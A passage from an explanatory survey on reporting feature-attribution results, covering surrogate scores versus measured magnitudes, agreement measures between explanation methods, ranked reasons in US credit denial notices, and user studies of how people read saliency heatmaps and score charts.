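MDA's lead is much larger on MAS than on the order-only tests, so its magnitudes help on MAS. It did not have the best deletion result on any of the three models, which Walker, Jha and Ewetz attribute to choosing the top patches for insertion. MDA is also slow, taking 13.3 seconds per image on the first model, while the other methods took between 0.01 and 1.1 seconds.

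The MAS results are weak evidence that the magnitudes are accurate, because MDA sets them to do well on that test. The paper's other tests mainly concern the order or location of the important patches. MDA did well on most of them, including one that tracks the model's accuracy as the least important pixels disappear (0.789, against 0.741 for the next best method). But unlike infidelity, none of these tests measures how much the output changes per unit of score.

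MDA also has a setting that replaces measured magnitudes with ranks, so we can see what is lost by using a rule. Each patch whose measured score is at least 0.005 gets (N − i)/N, where i is its rank and N is the number of patches. This is the linear rule with a different scale. On 100 images, using this setting lowered the MAS result from 0.472 to 0.235 for the first model in the table, from 0.666 to 0.599 for the second and from 0.611 to 0.578 for the third.

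Only part of this loss comes from the magnitudes themselves. The order-only result for the first model also fell, from 0.605 to 0.462, although the patches kept their order. This is probably because the method enlarges the grid of patch scores to the size of the picture before testing. If enlarging the grid blends neighbouring patches, changing the magnitudes can change the order of the pixels. An analyst who gives surrogate scores to patches should therefore check that the ranking survives any later resizing.

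### Labelling surrogate scores

A label should state whether the scores came from a formula or from new measurements. If they came from a formula, the label should name it, give the number of elements, and warn readers not to interpret gaps, ratios or percentages. Heatmaps need this warning too. Zhou and Shah illustrate their method by shading the words of two reviews, and their caption says the shade represents importance. Since their numbers are shifted ranks, shading one word twice as dark as another does not mean it is twice as important.

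For measured magnitudes, the label should give the model output, the baseline, the order in which the analyst added or removed elements, what each number measures, and whether the analyst changed any number to match the ranking. The uncorrected measurements are worth publishing too, because a gain that contradicts the ranking can reveal that elements duplicate or depend on each other. In the example, the insertion gain of 0.05 for b is the clue that b duplicates a.

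The same ranking of a, b and c could carry any of these labels:

| Scores for a, b, c | Label |
|---|---|
| 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | Rank-order centroid weights for three elements. The spacing comes from the formula and does not describe the model. |
| 1, 0.40, 0.20 | LIMA scores with a base value of 1. Each gap is the absolute change in consistency plus collaboration when the lower-ranked region is added. Ratios and signs have no meaning. |
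| 0.35, 0.30, 0.10 | Average of the insertion gain and the deletion loss in the order a, b, c, from an empty picture, in units of the model's output. The order required no corrections. |

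## Choosing what to report

A label tells readers where the numbers came from, but the analyst still has to decide whether readers need numbers at all. That depends on the question they want to answer:

| Reader's question | What to report |
|---|---|
| Which element should I inspect first? | A ranking, with near-ties marked |
| How much of the output does this element explain? | Complete scores, with the total and the baseline |
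| Is this element negligible? | Its score, the noise, and a limit below which effects don't matter |
| Do two methods agree? | Ranks and signs, plus the scores if both methods use the same unit |

"Superb" ranks first in both S and T, so either will do for someone who wants to know which word to check first. But someone who ignores any effect smaller than 0.10 would treat "funny" as negligible in S (0.08) and not in T (0.35), although it ranks second in both. Under occlusion, even a score of zero may only mean that a word is redundant.

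### The case for each form

Rankings make it possible to compare methods whose scores have different units. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 24 said scores from different methods are not directly comparable, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns Shapley values. Most of them typically looked at the top 5 to 10 features, and 21 called the set of top features the most critical information they used.

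A ranking also avoids suggesting precision that the scores lack. A reader who sees 0.0832 may assume that every digit is meaningful, even if the noise is 0.02. But rounding the scores solves the same problem, and a ranking suggests false precision of its own when it gives nearly equal elements different ranks.

The order can also be more stable than the scores. In Patel's experiment with age ranges, KernelSHAP's scores moved by up to 59 times their sampling noise, which shows that the shift was real but not how large it was in units of the output. The median rank correlation still never fell below 0.979, and the top three features stayed the same. Patel points out that someone who wants a shortlist would notice no change, but someone who wants to know how much age mattered would get different numbers. Reporting only the rank correlation would hide this change.

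Scores are better than rankings for showing concentration, signs and near-ties. In the interviews, 19 of the 25 data scientists said that the direction of an effect was critical. One of them had seen two explanations of the same loan denial that both listed bankruptcy as a top feature, but disagreed on whether it contributed to the denial or counted against it. A ranking by absolute score, without signs, would have hidden this contradiction.

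An analyst can often report both the ranking and the scores by sorting the elements and printing each score beside its element. The choice between them matters most when space is short, when readers might misuse the numbers, or when a law prescribes the form.

### Measuring agreement between methods

From the interviews, Krishna and colleagues derived six measures of agreement between two explanations of the same output. Four of them compare top-k lists:

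- **Feature agreement:** the number of features in both lists, divided by k
- **Rank agreement:** the same, but counting only features with the same rank in both
- **Sign agreement:** the same, but counting only features with the same sign in both
- **Signed rank agreement:** the same, but counting only features with the same rank and sign in both

The other two compare the order of any set of features the user chooses. Rank correlation is Spearman's correlation over that set, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

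Krishna and colleagues take the top k by absolute score, so "yet" comes third in T and fourth in S. The four list measures give these results for S and T:

| Measure | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Sign agreement | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

All six measures can be computed from the absolute ranking and the signs, without the magnitudes. With k = 2, S and T agree perfectly on all four list measures, although their scores for "funny" are far apart. Over all four words, their rank correlation is 0.80 and their pairwise rank agreement is 0.83.

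An agreement figure is hard to interpret without k and the number of features. Krishna and colleagues tested six attribution methods with k = 5 on COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset about criminal defendants. Any two lists of five features chosen from seven share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.60, and random lists would average 0.71. On news texts, with k = 11, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

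The size of the elements being scored also matters. On image regions, LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank agreement of 0.85. On single pixels, the rank correlation was 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

To compare magnitudes, *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) also uses the Euclidean distance between two sets of scores. The distance is 0.43 between S and T, but 5.47 between S and a copy of S with every score multiplied by ten, so it is only useful when both methods use the same unit. Pearson's correlation doesn't depend on the unit. It is 0.64 for S and T, and 1 for S and the multiplied copy.

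*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods for scoring columns in databases with several linked tables, and measured agreement on rankings separately from agreement on score distributions. Most methods ranked the columns similarly when the model predicted a number, but less similarly when it predicted a class. Two Shapley approximations and a method that blanks out one column at a time often agreed on both the ranking and the distribution. The fourth method, mask learning, often distributed its scores differently, probably because it looks for a set of columns sufficient for the prediction and treats each column as either in or out.

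Comparing two methods does not show which, if either, is right, even when they agree. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

### Credit notices in the United States

US lenders that use models have to turn scores into a list of reasons when they refuse an application. Under section 1002.9(b) of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the statement of reasons must be specific and "indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance, says in its official interpretation that the regulation sets no fixed number of reasons, but that more than four are unlikely to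 help the applicant.

Shanklin and colleagues set out the other requirements. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender scored, and the notice may not leave out a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and can choose its own method of selecting the reasons. One method suggested in the interpretation is to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score, then pick the factors with the largest shortfalls. None of these provisions requires the lender to list the reasons in order of importance.

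The Fair Credit Reporting Act does require an order, but for a different list, the "key factors" behind a credit score. The score summarizes a person's credit record in one number. Section 1681g of the U.S. Code defines key factors as the elements that adversely affected the score, listed in order of their effect on it. Under section 1681m, a lender that refuses credit because of information in a credit report must disclose the credit score it used and the key factors, normally no more than four. The applicant therefore learns the score and a ranked top-k list, but not how many points each factor took off the score.

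A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) kept the order but defined key factors as elements "affecting" the score, whether they raised or lowered it. Under that definition, a list without plus or minus signs could include both kinds of factors without distinguishing them.

Nair and colleagues, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed a procedure for choosing the principal reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the procedure has four steps:

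1. Group related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose the profile of an approved applicant as the reference.
3. Calculate the log-odds of default, log(p/(1 − p)), for the applicant and for the reference. Divide the difference among the factors using Shapley values.
4. Sort the factors by score and name the top k in the notice.

Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four factors. A short credit history and high utilization (use of most of the available credit) raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency, meaning late payments, raises the log-odds by 3, and recent credit inquiries raise them by 2.5:

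| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if corrected alone | In a two-reason notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | yes |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | yes |
| Short history | 2 | 4 | no |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 | no |

Suppose the applicant's log-odds are 3.5 above the limit for approval. Correcting either of the listed factors alone would not be enough, while correcting either of the omitted ones would. The notice does not show this, how far the application was from approval, or that the omitted factors account for 4 of the 9.5 points (42%). The applicant would also have no reason to check the utilization figure, even if it was wrong.

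Adding the Shapley values to the notice would not solve this, because the applicant would see only a 2 beside each omitted factor. The effect of correcting each factor alone would be more useful, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that this measure fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, because both then score zero.

The list also depends on the reference profile. In their illustration, Nair and colleagues use a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues prefer one close to the approval limit, because applicants need to know where they fell short of approval rather than how they differ from an excellent customer.

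Any short list of reasons can mislead applicants who think it covers everything they need to fix. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which studies explanations of denied requests, describes an applicant who is told only one of three reasons for a refusal, fixes that problem, reapplies and is refused again. It recommends naming every reason or stating that more than one applies. For access to computer systems, it notes that a full list could help an attacker work out the rules.

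### How people read scores

Readers may not take in the scores an analyst gives them. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues tested this in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022). They showed each of 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from English reviews, with the words shaded red according to random scores. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the 7,442 usable ratings to separate the effect of the shading from other influences.

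A word's shade had by far the largest effect on its rating, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, fell in longer sentences, and were higher for words with strong positive or negative meanings. People partly convert scores into ranks on their own. A word with the same shade got a lower rating when other words in the sentence were darker, and one worker rated a word 3 because it had the third-darkest shade, although 3 was towards the unimportant end of the scale.

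Schuff and colleagues repeated the study in German with 25 people and confirmed the effects of word length and sentence length, but not of rank. In a third study, 60 people saw Integrated Gradients scores as shading, as corrected shading or as bar charts. Word length and rank both had an effect with ordinary shading. Bar charts removed the effect of word length but not of rank. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), a follow-up, reproduced the word-length effect with SHAP values on Wikipedia texts.

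Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, tested whether words work better than shading. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics guessed a classifier's predictions for 80 film reviews and 120 news articles, and rated how easy each explanation was to understand on a scale from 1 to 7. They saw a heatmap, extracted passages (for reviews only), a fixed sentence template filled with high-scoring words, or a description that GPT-3.5 wrote from the scores:

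| Form | Correct guesses, reviews | Ease, reviews | Correct guesses, news | Ease, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 90.8% | 4.35 | 79.8% | 5.02 |
| Extracted passages | 85.9% | 4.00 | – | – |
| Template | 87.5% | 4.67 | 79.5% | 4.90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.1% | 5.88 | 77.6% | 5.77 |

People found the GPT-3.5 descriptions easiest, but guessed correctly least often with them on news. The descriptions were also sometimes inaccurate, and one changed "good premise" to "bad premise". Comparing the template with the heatmap is the closest to a test of a list against scores, because the template names words from the same scores without giving numbers. The template did slightly worse than the heatmap on reviews and about equally well on news. This is weak evidence for either form, because there were ten participants and the sentences differ from a heatmap in more than the missing magnitudes.

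Feldhus and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of the total absolute score held by the words an explanation mentions. Guesses were more accurate for texts where the template had above-average coverage, even when people saw the heatmap (94.4% for reviews). The researchers suggest that explanations are easier to understand when a few words have most of the score. A one-word list has 79% coverage for S and 33% for T, so it summarizes S much better. Participants showed little interest in numeric scores, rating their usefulness at 2.4 to 2.6 out of 5.

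In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 335 people to predict a model's output from five attributes. Some saw signed scores, some saw unsigned scores (with the negative ones set to zero), and some saw no explanation. People with signed scores did marginally better than those with unsigned scores and significantly better than those with no explanation.

Rawshan and colleagues inferred people's strategies by fitting models of human reasoning to their answers. With signed scores, everyone except those whose answers were best explained by guessing seemed to roughly add up the scores. With unsigned scores, only 37% to 39% seemed to do this, and 22% to 35% seemed to ignore the explanation. A ranked list might make this task harder because it omits the magnitudes needed to add up scores, but the study did not test one.

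Other studies asked people what they thought of the explanations:

- In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), participants found colours, bars and explicit values useful in SHAP charts, but not numbered axes.
- Some of the experts in *The explanation dialogues* (2025) found SHAP charts confusing or potentially misleading, though one said that customers would at least know where to inquire further.
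- *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) gave its participants reasons in rank order, but it compared different sets of features, not different forms.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared people given the scores with people given only the ranked list from the same explanations. The advice to match the form to the question is therefore based mainly on what each form contains, not on evidence that following it leads to better decisions.

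### A reporting template

A short template can accompany any attribution result. The right-hand column fills it in for S, using the noise level from the earlier examples:

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Scores, ranking or top-k list, with the method and baseline | Scores for four words, from deleting each word; baseline: no words |
| Sorting rule | Signed or absolute, and which end comes first | Signed, highest first |
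| Ties | The rule for ties, and any pairs too close to order | "Funny" and "truly" tie, because their gap of 0.03 is less than 1.96 times its noise |
| Total | The change in output to explain, the sum of the scores, and the coverage of any short list | Output rises from 0.20 to 0.90; scores sum to 0.70; "superb" alone has a coverage of 79% |
| Noise | The spread over repeated runs, and what varied between them | Standard deviation of 0.02 per score, from new random seeds on the same model |
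| Origin of the numbers | Original or surrogate, and whether the magnitudes have meaning | Original, in units of the model's output |

The last item needs care because a method's original scores may be meaningful only as a ranking. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* presents one such method, Ra-NEM, and explains that its values order the features correctly but don't show how far the classifier's output would fall. An analyst who publishes these values should label them "original, order only".
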